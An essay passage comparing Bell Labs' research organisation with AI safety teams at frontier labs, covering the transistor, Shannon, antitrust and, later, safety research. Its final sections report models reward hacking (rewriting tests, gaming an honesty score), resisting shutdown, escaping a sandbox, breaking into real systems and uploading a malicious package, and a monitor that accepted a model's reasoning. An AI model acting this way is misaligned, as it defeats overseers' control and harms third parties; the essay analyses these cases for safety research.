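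Newton and Darwin are weak evidence, because nobody remembers the curious people who found nothing. As with Bush's argument, unpredictability is mainly a reason to back many projects within a promising area, which is close to the team's advice to explore in a promising setting. Ngo's objection is stronger against the time limit. Lu's project needed a month or two, and ARC's bet could not succeed in two weeks. A short limit may suit a researcher with a dozen similarly promising ideas but still be a bad rule for a whole field, since some of the best ideas may take longer to show results. The team doesn't propose it for the whole field, and admits that it can't easily tell how many people now work on ambitious reverse-engineering.

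### When the score replaces the question

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries that researchers who try both to understand a model and to beat other methods on a safety task will end up doing only the second. Once others recognise only better scores as progress, nobody asks what the work revealed about the model. Interpretability researchers also have to do the extra work of studying a network's internals, while their competitors can just write a better prompt. Projects will therefore survive if they outperform prompting, even if they don't improve anyone's understanding of the model.

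The usual reply is to choose tasks that nobody can do well without understanding. Google DeepMind recommends an exercise in which one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another has to discover it. But even this exercise allowed a shortcut, because the investigators had a dataset that included some of the suspicious training documents, and some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search. The team still values the exercise, though it doubts that such solutions would work on a real hidden goal.

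*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* offers a more general remedy, which is for interpretability researchers to choose problems that don't reduce to a model's inputs and outputs, since ordinary machine learning is good at enforcing properties that depend only on those. Suppose two models give the same correct answers, one by following the argument and the other by guessing what the examiner wants. Scoring those answers can't distinguish the models. A researcher who can distinguish them, and who predicts how each will behave when the examiner is wrong, has learned something that a better prompt would not have revealed.

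*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes making understanding part of the task by training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part, which receives only that list, answers people's questions about the model. More data and computing power should make the assistant better, and researchers can check many of its answers. However, the assistant might capture how the model works while its users understand only a list of words. That may be enough for them to catch a fault, but it isn't obvious that they could tell why a fix works.

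### A distinct practice or a compromise?

If "use-inspired" means only that researchers have a practical purpose, it describes nearly everyone in this debate, and applying the label would change nothing. There is also little sign that good researchers keep understanding and use apart. *Fundamental vs applied mechanistic interpretability research* gives the example of the logit lens, a tool that shows what a model would answer if it stopped partway through its calculation. The tool's results support the theory that language models improve a guess step by step. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), argues that AI needs deep causal theories as much as epidemiology needs genetics, and that researchers should test those theories on problems that matter.

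The label does describe a distinct practice once a simple fix has worked, because Google DeepMind would often stop there and a use-inspired basic researcher would keep investigating. In the shutdown study, the team found an instruction that always stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted despite it. Google DeepMind could only speculate that models trained for coding tend to treat the shutdown script as a puzzle. Researchers who had gone on to ask why the instruction worked, and what kind of training would defeat it, might have predicted the exception, though they might also have spent months on a quirk of one model.

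The team stops because it thinks that most findings about present models will not apply directly to future ones, and that researchers mainly learn which methods are worth trying next time. Gao expects explanations to last longer than fixes, and the ICML paper expresses hope that they will. So far the evidence supports the team's warning that researchers easily fool themselves without an outside test. Neither the autoencoder results nor the Sonnet audit shows whether explanations carry over to future models better than methods do.

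Researchers could test whether explaining repairs is worth the money by giving two teams equal budgets and the same 20 faults in one model. Both teams would repair each fault with the simplest method that works. One would spend the rest of its budget testing the repairs in more situations, and the other would spend it explaining why they work. Before the next model came out, both would write down which repairs they expected to still work on it. If the explaining team were clearly better at predicting the failures, use-inspired basic research would be worth its extra cost. If the two teams did equally well, it would look more like a compromise that spends money on unnecessary understanding. The comparison would have to include a model that differs a lot from the first, because almost any repair may survive a small update, and Gao's argument is about large changes.

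## How Bell Labs joined basic research to the telephone system

Staff at Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, regularly had to decide whether to keep looking for an explanation after an easy fix had worked. The organisation employed thousands of engineers to improve the telephones, and a few hundred scientists who could spend years finding out why a material behaved as it did. The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary RD Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) dates the founding of Bell Labs to 1 January 1925 and says it is doubtful that any other organisation has had as much effect on modern technology. Its staff invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system.

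### A network full of problems

The Bell System was made up of AT&T, its local telephone companies, its manufacturer Western Electric, and Bell Labs. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues report in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017) that by 1956 the Bell System controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Western Electric made more than 90% of the equipment. Bell Labs was therefore responsible for solving almost any problem with American telephones, and had a ready customer for almost any improvement it made.

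Some of the problems came from parts that wore out. A voice signal fades as it travels, so a long line needs amplifiers along the way. Early amplifiers used vacuum tubes that lasted about 1,000 hours. On a line with 100 of these tubes, one would fail every ten hours on average. According to a National Academies memoir, a group under Mervin Kelly, a physicist who later ran Bell Labs, raised the life of a tube to 80,000 hours, which would cut failures on that line to about one a month. Batteries wore out too. In 1950, according to the Bell Laboratories Record (1951), the telephone companies were due to receive batteries that would last at least 40% longer, because chemists had replaced the antimony in their lead alloy with calcium.

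Other problems came from the network's growth. The historian Lillian Hoddeson traces AT&T's in-house research to the technical needs this growth created between 1907 and 1924. One need was to carry a voice across the continent. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* credits the physicist Harold Arnold with improving the vacuum tube just before the First World War and laying the groundwork for the first coast-to-coast line. In Hoddeson's account, contact with outside scientists between 1925 and 1935 drew some of this technical work towards more fundamental questions, which led to a group studying the physics of solids by 1945. This progression took almost forty years, and no one manager planned all of it.

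Kelly explained the division of labour in a 1950 lecture to the Royal Society. Systems engineers kept track of the telephone companies' needs and the researchers' findings, and worked out which new systems were worth building. Development engineers then designed those systems. The systems engineers did not set problems for the basic researchers. Research managers influenced the basic researchers mainly by deciding which sciences the laboratory should pursue.

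The research department's scope was broad at first. Arnold, its first head, listed chemistry, metallurgy, magnetism, optics and mathematics among its fields, and even physiology, psychology and meteorology. By about 1960, Bell Labs had no geneticists, few organic chemists and no group in nuclear physics, the economist Richard Nelson found in *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962). Managers hired people in fields where a discovery would probably help communications, though nobody had banned the other subjects.

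### Who chose the questions

Most of Bell Labs' staff did not do basic research. Nelson counted about 11,000 employees, a third of them professional scientists and engineers. About 85% of these professionals developed particular devices and systems for the telephone network or the military. The research staff numbered about 500, less than 5% of the workforce, and some of them also had practical objectives. The proportion was similar decades later, when MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead Long Live Bell Labs* reported about 1,300 researchers among roughly 24,000 staff.

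This 5% share is close to the Bowman committee's pre-war estimate for industry as a whole, although the committee counted dollars rather than people. So Bell Labs probably didn't give basic research an unusually large share. But 5% of such a large laboratory was still a lot of scientists, and they could count on being there for years.

The Good Science Project's *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* points out that the basic researchers, unlike the development engineers, did not have ordinary bosses or assigned projects. James Fisk, the president of Bell Labs in Nelson's time, believed there was "no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business". He thought that only one or two scientific problems in a thousand would truly benefit both science and the company, and that scientists in the right atmosphere would choose those problems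 themselves.

Nelson gave a more careful argument for this freedom. A scientist often has a hunch about which experiment is promising but can't yet put it into words, so a manager who demands a justification will get a poor one. Basic researchers also need to coordinate with only a few colleagues, whose work they already know. Their reputation and curiosity both give them reason to leave a project that is going badly for a better one. Freedom also helped Bell Labs hire scientists who would have refused to work in any other industrial laboratory, even though its salaries were not especially high.

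AT&T used so many technologies that a major advance in the physics of materials was very likely to help it somewhere. A firm with only a few products can't expect an unpredictable discovery to be useful to it, and Nelson thought basic research made little sense for many organisations.

This freedom had limits. A researcher could usually pursue a new interest for a while. If the work proved interesting and possibly useful, others would join in and managers would hire more people. If not, somebody would eventually ask the researcher to return to the laboratory's concerns or leave. Managers gave senior scientists more time than new ones, but they made no exception for famous scientists. Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from the Milky Way while tracing static on radio-telephone calls, and Bell Labs still asked him to change his line of research.

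### The transistor, planned and unplanned

The telephone network of the 1930s amplified signals with vacuum tubes, which burned out and used a lot of power, and connected calls with mechanical relays, which were slow. William Shockley, a physicist who joined Bell Labs that decade, later recalled Kelly saying he wanted to replace the relays with electronic switches.

Semiconductors, such as germanium and silicon, looked like a possible replacement. They conduct electricity less well than metals do, and in the right arrangement they let current through more easily in one direction than in the other. Vacuum tubes could do that too, and they could also amplify once engineers added a third electrode, so many physicists guessed that a semiconductor could somehow amplify as well. But tubes had advanced faster in the 1920s, largely because engineers understood them better and could see how to improve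 them.

In the summer of 1945 Shockley persuaded Kelly and others to bring the laboratory's solid-state researchers together. John Bardeen, a theorist hired for the new group, gave Kelly much of the credit for the programme. The managers deliberately chose the field and the mix of people because they wanted physicists, chemists and metallurgists close enough to help each other. The whole solid-state group cost about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, probably fewer than half of whom worked on semiconductors.

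Bell Labs' early project reports gave the aim as knowledge of semiconductors and mentioned devices only as examples of what might follow. Shockley wanted an amplifier and was sure he could make one, but several of his colleagues had little interest in practical applications.

Shockley planned the first attempt in detail. He would apply an electric field to a piece of semiconductor without touching it. The field should change the number of electrons free to move, and therefore the current, so that a small signal could control a larger one. His calculations predicted that the device would amplify, but in experiments in 1946 and 1947 the effect was about a thousandth of the predicted size and sometimes in the wrong direction.

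Bardeen suggested that the field was acting on electrons trapped at the surface, and that these hardly affected the number free to move inside. Other physicists had already proposed that such surface states might exist, but nobody had realised how important they were. The group could have switched to another design, but Bardeen and the experimenter Walter Brattain spent months on an unplanned study of the surface, partly to rescue Shockley's amplifier and partly because they found the puzzle exciting. This is a very clear example of Stokes's use-inspired basic research, since the question about surfaces came directly from a failed device.

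On 17 November 1947, according to the historians Riordan and Hoddeson (1997), Brattain followed a suggestion from Robert Gibney, a chemist in the group, and found that he could neutralise the surface states by immersing the semiconductor in a conducting liquid. Four days later he and Bardeen were trying to build a field-effect amplifier with a metal point pressed into the semiconductor.

During these experiments they also found that when they put two contacts on a germanium crystal, a current through one affected the current through the other. Electrons carried most of the current in their crystal, but it also contained a few "holes", places where an electron is missing, which move like positive charges. Physicists knew about these minority carriers but had mostly ignored them. The first contact was injecting holes into the germanium, and these flowed to the second contact and let more current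 through. Bardeen reasoned that this device, the point-contact transistor, would amplify power if the contacts were only a few thousandths of an inch apart, and on 16 December it did.

Nelson calls the discovery partly accidental and admits that his account of it is too neat. The effect surprised the experimenters, but they moved the contacts closer together on purpose, and they recognized it at once because they had been looking for an amplifier.

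Shockley then used the new idea to design a different amplifier, the junction transistor, in about a month. It has a thin layer of one type of semiconductor between two layers of another, and minority carriers cross the middle layer. He worked out the principle first, and nobody built a reliable one until 1951. He designed it deliberately, but nobody could have planned it in 1945, because nobody then saw that minority carriers mattered.

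The group also relied on a good deal of work by others. In his Nobel lecture, *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor*, Bardeen (1956) credited theory from the 1930s and the purer germanium and silicon of the 1940s. Much of the purification came from wartime radar projects, which were highly applied.

One of those projects was at Purdue University, where a group under Karl Lark-Horovitz had been studying germanium since 1942. Ralph Bray (1997) was a graduate student there. More than forty years later he heard Bardeen lecture on the invention, learned that Bell Labs had feared Purdue would invent the transistor first, and set out to find out why it hadn't. He, too, considers the discovery an accident, but he adds Pasteur's remark that chance favours the prepared mind. Nelson's explanation is that a laboratory needs scientists who care about devices. If someone with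 no interest in amplifiers had worked out the same theory, it might have taken years for anyone to realize it could lead to a transistor. One near miss can't prove this, and Bell Labs also had more people, but few histories of invention offer as good a comparison.

### Getting the transistor out of the laboratory

The first transistors were handmade, and their performance could change if someone slammed a door. Shockley's group did not try to fix this. Bell Labs discouraged its researchers from developing a device beyond a simple working model, because practical work could easily have used up all their time. Early in 1948, Bell Labs set up a separate development group under the engineer Jack Morton, and by 1950 more people were developing transistors than researching them.

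Morton's engineers improved the point-contact device, tested it in many uses and made enough transistors for the trials, then later worked on cost. Basic knowledge and manufacturing continued to improve each other, because junction transistors needed extremely pure and regular crystals. Gordon Teal and J. B. Little developed a way to pull single crystals from melted germanium, and William Pfann invented zone refining, in which a narrow molten band moves along a bar and carries the impurities to one end. Bell Labs spent more on making the transistor reliable and affordable than it had spent on the research behind it.

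Western Electric then had to manufacture the new parts, and the telephone companies had to install them, sometimes reluctantly. In the National Academy of Sciences memoir of Kelly, a former AT&T chairman recalls that Kelly constantly pushed the operating managers to adopt new things, which led to many heated arguments. PBS (1999) reports that transistors became standard in telephone service while Kelly was president, between 1951 and 1959. On that timetable, Bell Labs took somewhere between three and twelve years to bring its own invention into ordinary use.

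Jack Morton, whose career Sparks describes in *Jack Andrew Morton*, spent 35 years at Bell Labs and became its vice-president for electronic technology. He turned this experience into a rule about barriers and bonds. Two groups can be separated by working in different places or by answering to different managers. Morton thought that one of these separations was useful but that both together were usually fatal. Under his rule, groups with different managers should share a building, and groups in different cities should share a manager.

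Research and development at Bell Labs had different managers, so a development manager with a deadline couldn't take people off basic research. But the two groups shared a building, attended each other's seminars and met informally. Western Electric, which made the product, was a separate company with distant factories. To avoid being separated from it by both organization and distance, Bell Labs placed some of its own development engineers in the factories, where they worked alongside the people who would make the product while still belonging to the same company as the laboratory staff.

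The rule guards against two opposite dangers. Urgent work displaces basic research when there is no barrier between them, as the Bowman committee's perverse law predicts, and when there are two barriers, the people who could use the results never hear about them. Bush had proposed an independent agency for basic research, which protects it well but doesn't bring it closer to users. Bell Labs suggests that a company can protect basic research in-house, at least while it can afford to.

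### Shannon's looser tie to the network

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in the company's technical journal in 1948. He had worked on secret codes during the war, and he wanted to know how much information any channel could carry, whether a telephone wire or a radio link. Unlike the semiconductor group, he had no list of devices that his work might lead to.

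He measured information in bits, each of which settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. For a channel with random background noise, the limit is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B the range of frequencies the channel passes, and S/N the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line that passes 3,000 cycles per second, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, can carry about 30,000 bits per second. Doubling the signal's power adds only about 3,000 more.

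Shannon also proved that at any rate below the limit, a clever enough code can make errors on a noisy line as rare as you like. This surprised engineers, who had assumed that the only way to reduce errors was to send more slowly or use more power. The proof shows that such codes exist but doesn't provide a practical one, and engineers took until the 1990s to find codes that came close to the limit.

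Shannon's work is hard to place in a quadrant. A telephone company wants to know how much traffic its lines can carry, but no equipment failure had forced Shannon to ask, and he could have studied the question at a university. The telephone network probably helped by giving him many real channels to generalise from and a laboratory that could wait for the results. His case counts against citing Bell Labs as proof that research has to start from a practical fault, and also against citing the transistor as proof of the opposite.

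### Telephone bills and patents

AT&T was a monopoly whose prices regulators controlled. They let it charge enough to cover its approved costs and earn a limited return. Suppose that Bell Labs spent an extra million dollars on physics. A company with competitors would have had to take that out of its profits, but AT&T could hope to recover it through slightly higher telephone bills. (Frontier labs have no comparable arrangement.)

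Bell Labs had steady, plentiful funding. Jon Gertner, who wrote a history of the laboratory, reports in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *What Made Bell Labs So Successful?* that by the early 1980s it had about 25,000 staff and a budget of $2 billion, or about $7 billion in today's money. He thinks the greatest benefit of the monopoly was the time it gave researchers. The laboratory first conceived of a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and did not begin testing one in Chicago until the late 1970s. He also stresses that scientists knew a good idea would go into a working network, because the company that paid for the research owned the factories and the lines.

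The same arrangement kept other companies out. In January 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing them of monopolising the market for telephone equipment. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied hard against the breakup. The case ended in January 1956 with a settlement (a consent decree). AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked.

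The 1956 consent decree released 7,820 Bell patents, 58% of which had their main use outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues compared these patents with similar ones from other companies, matched by year, technology and earlier citations. Over five years, other companies' patents cited the Bell patents 17% more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, old companies. The later journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also found a lasting increase in innovation.

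But all of this happened outside telecommunications. The local telephone companies still refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made, so a rival with free access to Bell's patents had nobody to sell to. Inventors may simply have been more willing to cite a patent once it was free, but the difference between industries is harder to explain that way. That difference also complicates the usual praise of Bell Labs. Close ties to one network helped its scientists get their ideas into telephones, but the world got considerably more from the same research once a court order let outsiders use it.

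A federal investigation in 1934 found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents but actively used only 4,225.

### What Bell Labs missed

Being close to one large customer also affected which technologies managers valued. An ordinary telephone call reserved a path through the network until somebody hung up. Computers send data in bursts, so a reserved path stands idle most of the time. The Arpanet, a military-funded computer network that began in 1969, cut messages into small packets so that many users could share the same lines. Bell Labs' managers had spent decades perfecting a network of reserved paths, and Gertner writes that they saw no value in the Arpanet, although it eventually led to the internet.

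Bell Labs also fell behind in developing its own invention, the transistor. *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip* (Riordan, 2006) recounts that Morton had led the effort to make the transistor a commercial product, but Texas Instruments and Fairchild put whole circuits on a single chip. Despite its good organisation, Bell Labs also lost Bardeen, who was unhappy working with Shockley. Kelly had been warned about the problem but did nothing. Bardeen left for the University of Illinois, where he later won a second Nobel Prize for explaining why some metals lose all electrical resistance in extreme cold.

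Another antitrust suit, which the government filed in 1974, ended the monopoly. Under the settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. It kept Bell Labs and Western Electric but lost their guaranteed customer. The local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58% in 1986.

Many people feared for Bell Labs when the Bell System was broken up. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that the break-up reduced patenting by Bell and its successors by about 24%, but did not reduce the number of their most important inventions. Total telecommunications patents by American inventors rose by 19% compared with similar technologies, because other companies more than made up the difference. The new patents also covered a wider range of approaches.

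The country seems to have gained more than it lost, at least in patents. The effect on long-term research is less clear, because the estimates only cover the years up to 1990. Bell Labs had taken thirty years to bring mobile phones from a concept to a trial, so it could have gone on turning old research into important patents for most of that time.

The laboratory's job did change, and Gertner describes how its staff, budget and remit steadily shrank. AT&T spun it off in 1996 as part of the equipment maker Lucent, which had to compete for its customers. Arun Netravali, who ran Bell Labs under Lucent, told MIT Technology Review that its researchers should threaten the company's existing businesses before an outsider did. That was a reasonable lesson to draw from the Arpanet, but it required researchers to pay attention to the market in a way that Shockley's group had not had to in the two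 years before the transistor.

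## Could an AI safety team work like Bell Labs?

A frontier lab has to compete for customers, as Lucent did, so it can't be as patient as the old AT&T. But its safety researchers, like Bell Labs' scientists, have an advantage over most academics because they work next to a large system that keeps going wrong in ways nobody fully understands.

| Feature | Bell Labs, around 1950 | Safety team in a frontier lab, 2025–26 |
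|---|---|---|
| Source of problems | Worn-out parts, growing traffic, puzzles in related sciences | Misbehaviour in training, tests and use; worries about future models |
| Access to the working system | The whole telephone network | The company's models, training tasks and logs, often before release |
| Route from result to use | Development engineers, then Western Electric, then the telephone companies | Changes to training or to pre-release audits |
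| Security of funding | Telephone bills that regulators approved | Sales and investors; managers can reassign staff |
| Time horizon | Years, sometimes decades | Often the next model |
| Freedom to publish | Wide for science | The company decides, with rivals and attackers in mind |
| Who judges success | Research managers, and eventually the network's operators | Mostly the company that wants to release the model |

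### From a faulty training task to an experiment

An AI safety team most resembles Bell Labs in where its problems come from and how fast an answer can reach the system. Frontier labs train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks, called environments, and training strengthens the behavior that earns a high score. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program might rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes.

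Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company's staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also raising its honesty score by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the environments and restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

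By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned them to use only after they were fixed.

After this maintenance work, Anthropic's researchers asked what a model would be like if nobody had done it. To find out, they trained one on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, this model broke out of its closed-off computer system and attacked other companies' infrastructure. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. The researchers ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several public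 Claude models, and none behaved as badly.

This resembles Bardeen and Brattain's study of surface states, because a practical failure raised a question about causes, and the answer should apply well beyond the original fault. A university group could have studied reward hacking in toy tasks, but it would not have had 80 faulty environments from a frontier lab's own training. The experiment is limited because Anthropic both ran and reported it, and because training a model only on faulty environments can't show how much harm a few of them do among thousands of good ones. It also did more to justify the company's repairs than to guide them, since the repairs had begun months before the experiment was published.

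Bell Labs took at least three years to get the transistor into ordinary telephone service, while Anthropic changed a training run within days. Developers can also use safety results in pre-release audits, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But managers can ignore a warning however quickly it reaches them. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI released a model after some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off", and that the company later called this the wrong decision. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

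### Staff, computing power and the choice of projects

Frontier labs publish very little about the size of their safety teams. When they declined to give figures for Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the columnist asked a business intelligence firm, Glass.ai, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. In March 2026, Glass.ai estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had 373 full-time safety staff, including 119 at Anthropic, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. xAI did not reply. The other three companies said the estimates were too low but did not provide alternative figures. Anthropic said this was because safety work goes on in all its key teams.

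Bell Labs also had about 11,000 employees when Nelson studied it, and about 500 of them were in research. The comparison overstates the AI companies' safety research effort, because Glass.ai counted anybody who might be making AI safer, including fellows on temporary contracts and people who report bugs for a reward, whereas Nelson's 500 left out the engineers who developed devices. Unless Glass.ai's estimate is far too low, only a small group at these four companies can be working on why models misbehave.

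Anthropic has since moved more people to safety. In spring 2026 it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In November, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was moving more than 100 other employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety projects. These moves don't necessarily mean more basic research. Anthropic says its spring security drive took priority over other work, including research where necessary, and that teams could return to their old jobs once they had met set criteria. That was probably a sensible response to an emergency, but the Bowman committee expected urgent work to drive out research in this way.

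There is even less information about computing power. The best-known figure is a promise from 2023, when OpenAI said its Superalignment team would get 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. There seems to be no public figure for how much computing power any frontier lab's safety researchers actually use.

Some projects at Anthropic come from its published Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets company-wide goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Many of these goals need several departments to work together. Other projects start in response to incidents, and some researchers, such as Lindsey, mostly follow their curiosity.

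Commercial incentives matter too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability. Only one was about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, and none was mainly about the risks from AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for companies to fund safety research (reputation, regulation and more useful products) and did not expect them to lead to much work on either neglected topic. That now looks too pessimistic for model organisms, because the model that Anthropic trained on 80 faulty environments is a model organism.

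### Six weeks

Bell Labs worried that Purdue would invent the transistor first, but no other company could have used it to take AT&T's customers. The leading American AI companies, by contrast, are often only a few months apart, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026. He was announcing that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January so that it could first improve its security and alignment work. Mathur reports that Amodei considered even this delay of at least six weeks substantial for the industry. Bardeen and Brattain spent far longer on surface states without putting AT&T in danger.

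Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to the stock market prospectus discussed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. The six-week delay goes slightly beyond that position. Anthropic's shares began trading only 11 days before the announcement, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing "costly delays" in launching models. Anthropic can't recover that cost through regulated telephone bills, so its shareholders have to bear it.

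Some of the people closest to safety work think this pressure is already doing damage. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research until he left in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his farewell post, in which he wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that October. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* discusses an essay in which Robinson wrote that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough. These complaints fit Bush's warning about research inside an operating organisation, though people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of the staff.

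### Faults that nobody notices

Callers knew at once when a telephone line failed, but a misaligned model can pass its tests, and even serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. A fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In a congressional letter, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and complained that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

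In the worst of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted that as the explanation. It later concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing, because there was strong evidence that the internet was real, and strengthening that evidence hardly changed the model's behavior until it was unambiguous. Anthropic also tested a new monitor, an AI system that checks a model's reasoning for sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed this incident because it also accepted the model's reasoning.

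Anthropic then built a simulated hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The drop is hard to interpret as progress, because in Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Nobody can tell from these results how they would behave on the real internet. Kelly's engineers had an easier job because a vacuum tube works no better on a test bench than it does in use.

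Hidden faults also make it hard to judge a safety team. The telephone companies would eventually find out whether a new amplifier worked. If a model causes no apparent trouble after a safety team has worked on it, the team may have succeeded, or a fault may still be hidden. Anthropic has added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release audits, but it expects other gaps remain.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

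AT&T benefited when a discovery turned out to have a second use. A safety team may not benefit, because a better understanding of neural networks can help people build more powerful ones and so leave less time to make them safe.

Training on human feedback is the standard example. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful and therefore easier to sell. Ngo thinks cases like this make it very difficult to classify research by its effects. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Christiano has defended developing the technique, while Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is much harder than Christiano does, regards most existing research as useless or harmful.

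Ngo falls back on the two criteria in his grid, understanding and attention to the worst a model might do. But he considers even understanding deep learning too broad a goal. He expects most research on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's numbers during training, to help people design better optimisers but reveal little about the trained models. So he prefers research that explains what happens inside a model to research that only describes its behaviour. His criteria seem useful for choosing between projects, but they can't remove the side-effects. Anthropic repaired its environments to reduce bad behaviour, but a model that no longer trains on broken tasks will presumably also be better at its job.

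A company has commercial reasons to prefer safety research with this kind of side-effect, which may be partly why human feedback was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count. Because rivals could benefit from the same side-effects, companies also have a reason to keep results secret. Secrecy can protect a company's lead or keep a dangerous method from spreading, but it also stops safety researchers elsewhere from checking the work. Anthropic did publish the full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis.

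### LawZero and other arrangements

LawZero, Bengio's non-profit in Montreal, has Bell Labs' long time horizon but is not part of a company. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it started in June 2025 with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing centre in Canada. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

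The money is for "Scientist AI", a system that would make honest predictions and have no goals of its own. Training on human approval rewards a model for an effect of its answers, which is pleasing the user. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes rewarding the system only for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence, and never for what happens after it answers. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to predict bank runs, because the prediction could start one. Under LawZero's rule, it would earn nothing for causing the run. The paper argues mathematically that, under certain conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Researchers still have to show that those conditions hold for a large model in practice.

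A company selling AI agents has little reason to fund this kind of use-inspired basic research. Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that competition pushes the labs to build ever more powerful systems and to believe that their own work must be beneficial. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* quotes LawZero's claim that its non-profit form insulates it "from market and government pressures". The claim about governments is harder to accept now that two of them are promising LawZero several times its initial funding.

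LawZero is also further from the working system. It planned to train on open-source models, demonstrate its method and then persuade donors, governments or AI labs to fund a version as large as the frontier models. Bengio thinks it has to be that large because a system that monitors an AI agent must be at least as smart as the agent. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would estimate the chance that an action by a model such as Claude or Gemini will cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. LawZero has no equivalent of Western Electric, which made what Bell Labs invented, so it will have to persuade other companies to use its guardrail.

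Another option is to let outsiders into the frontier labs. METR is investigating the Claude incidents under an agreement that gives it wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, though the two sides can extend it. Amodei also wants a law under which independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Outside access would help with judging safety work, because the company that wants to release the model would no longer be the judge. It is less suitable for basic research, because just finding a question can take a month or two, as it did for Lu's team at Anthropic.

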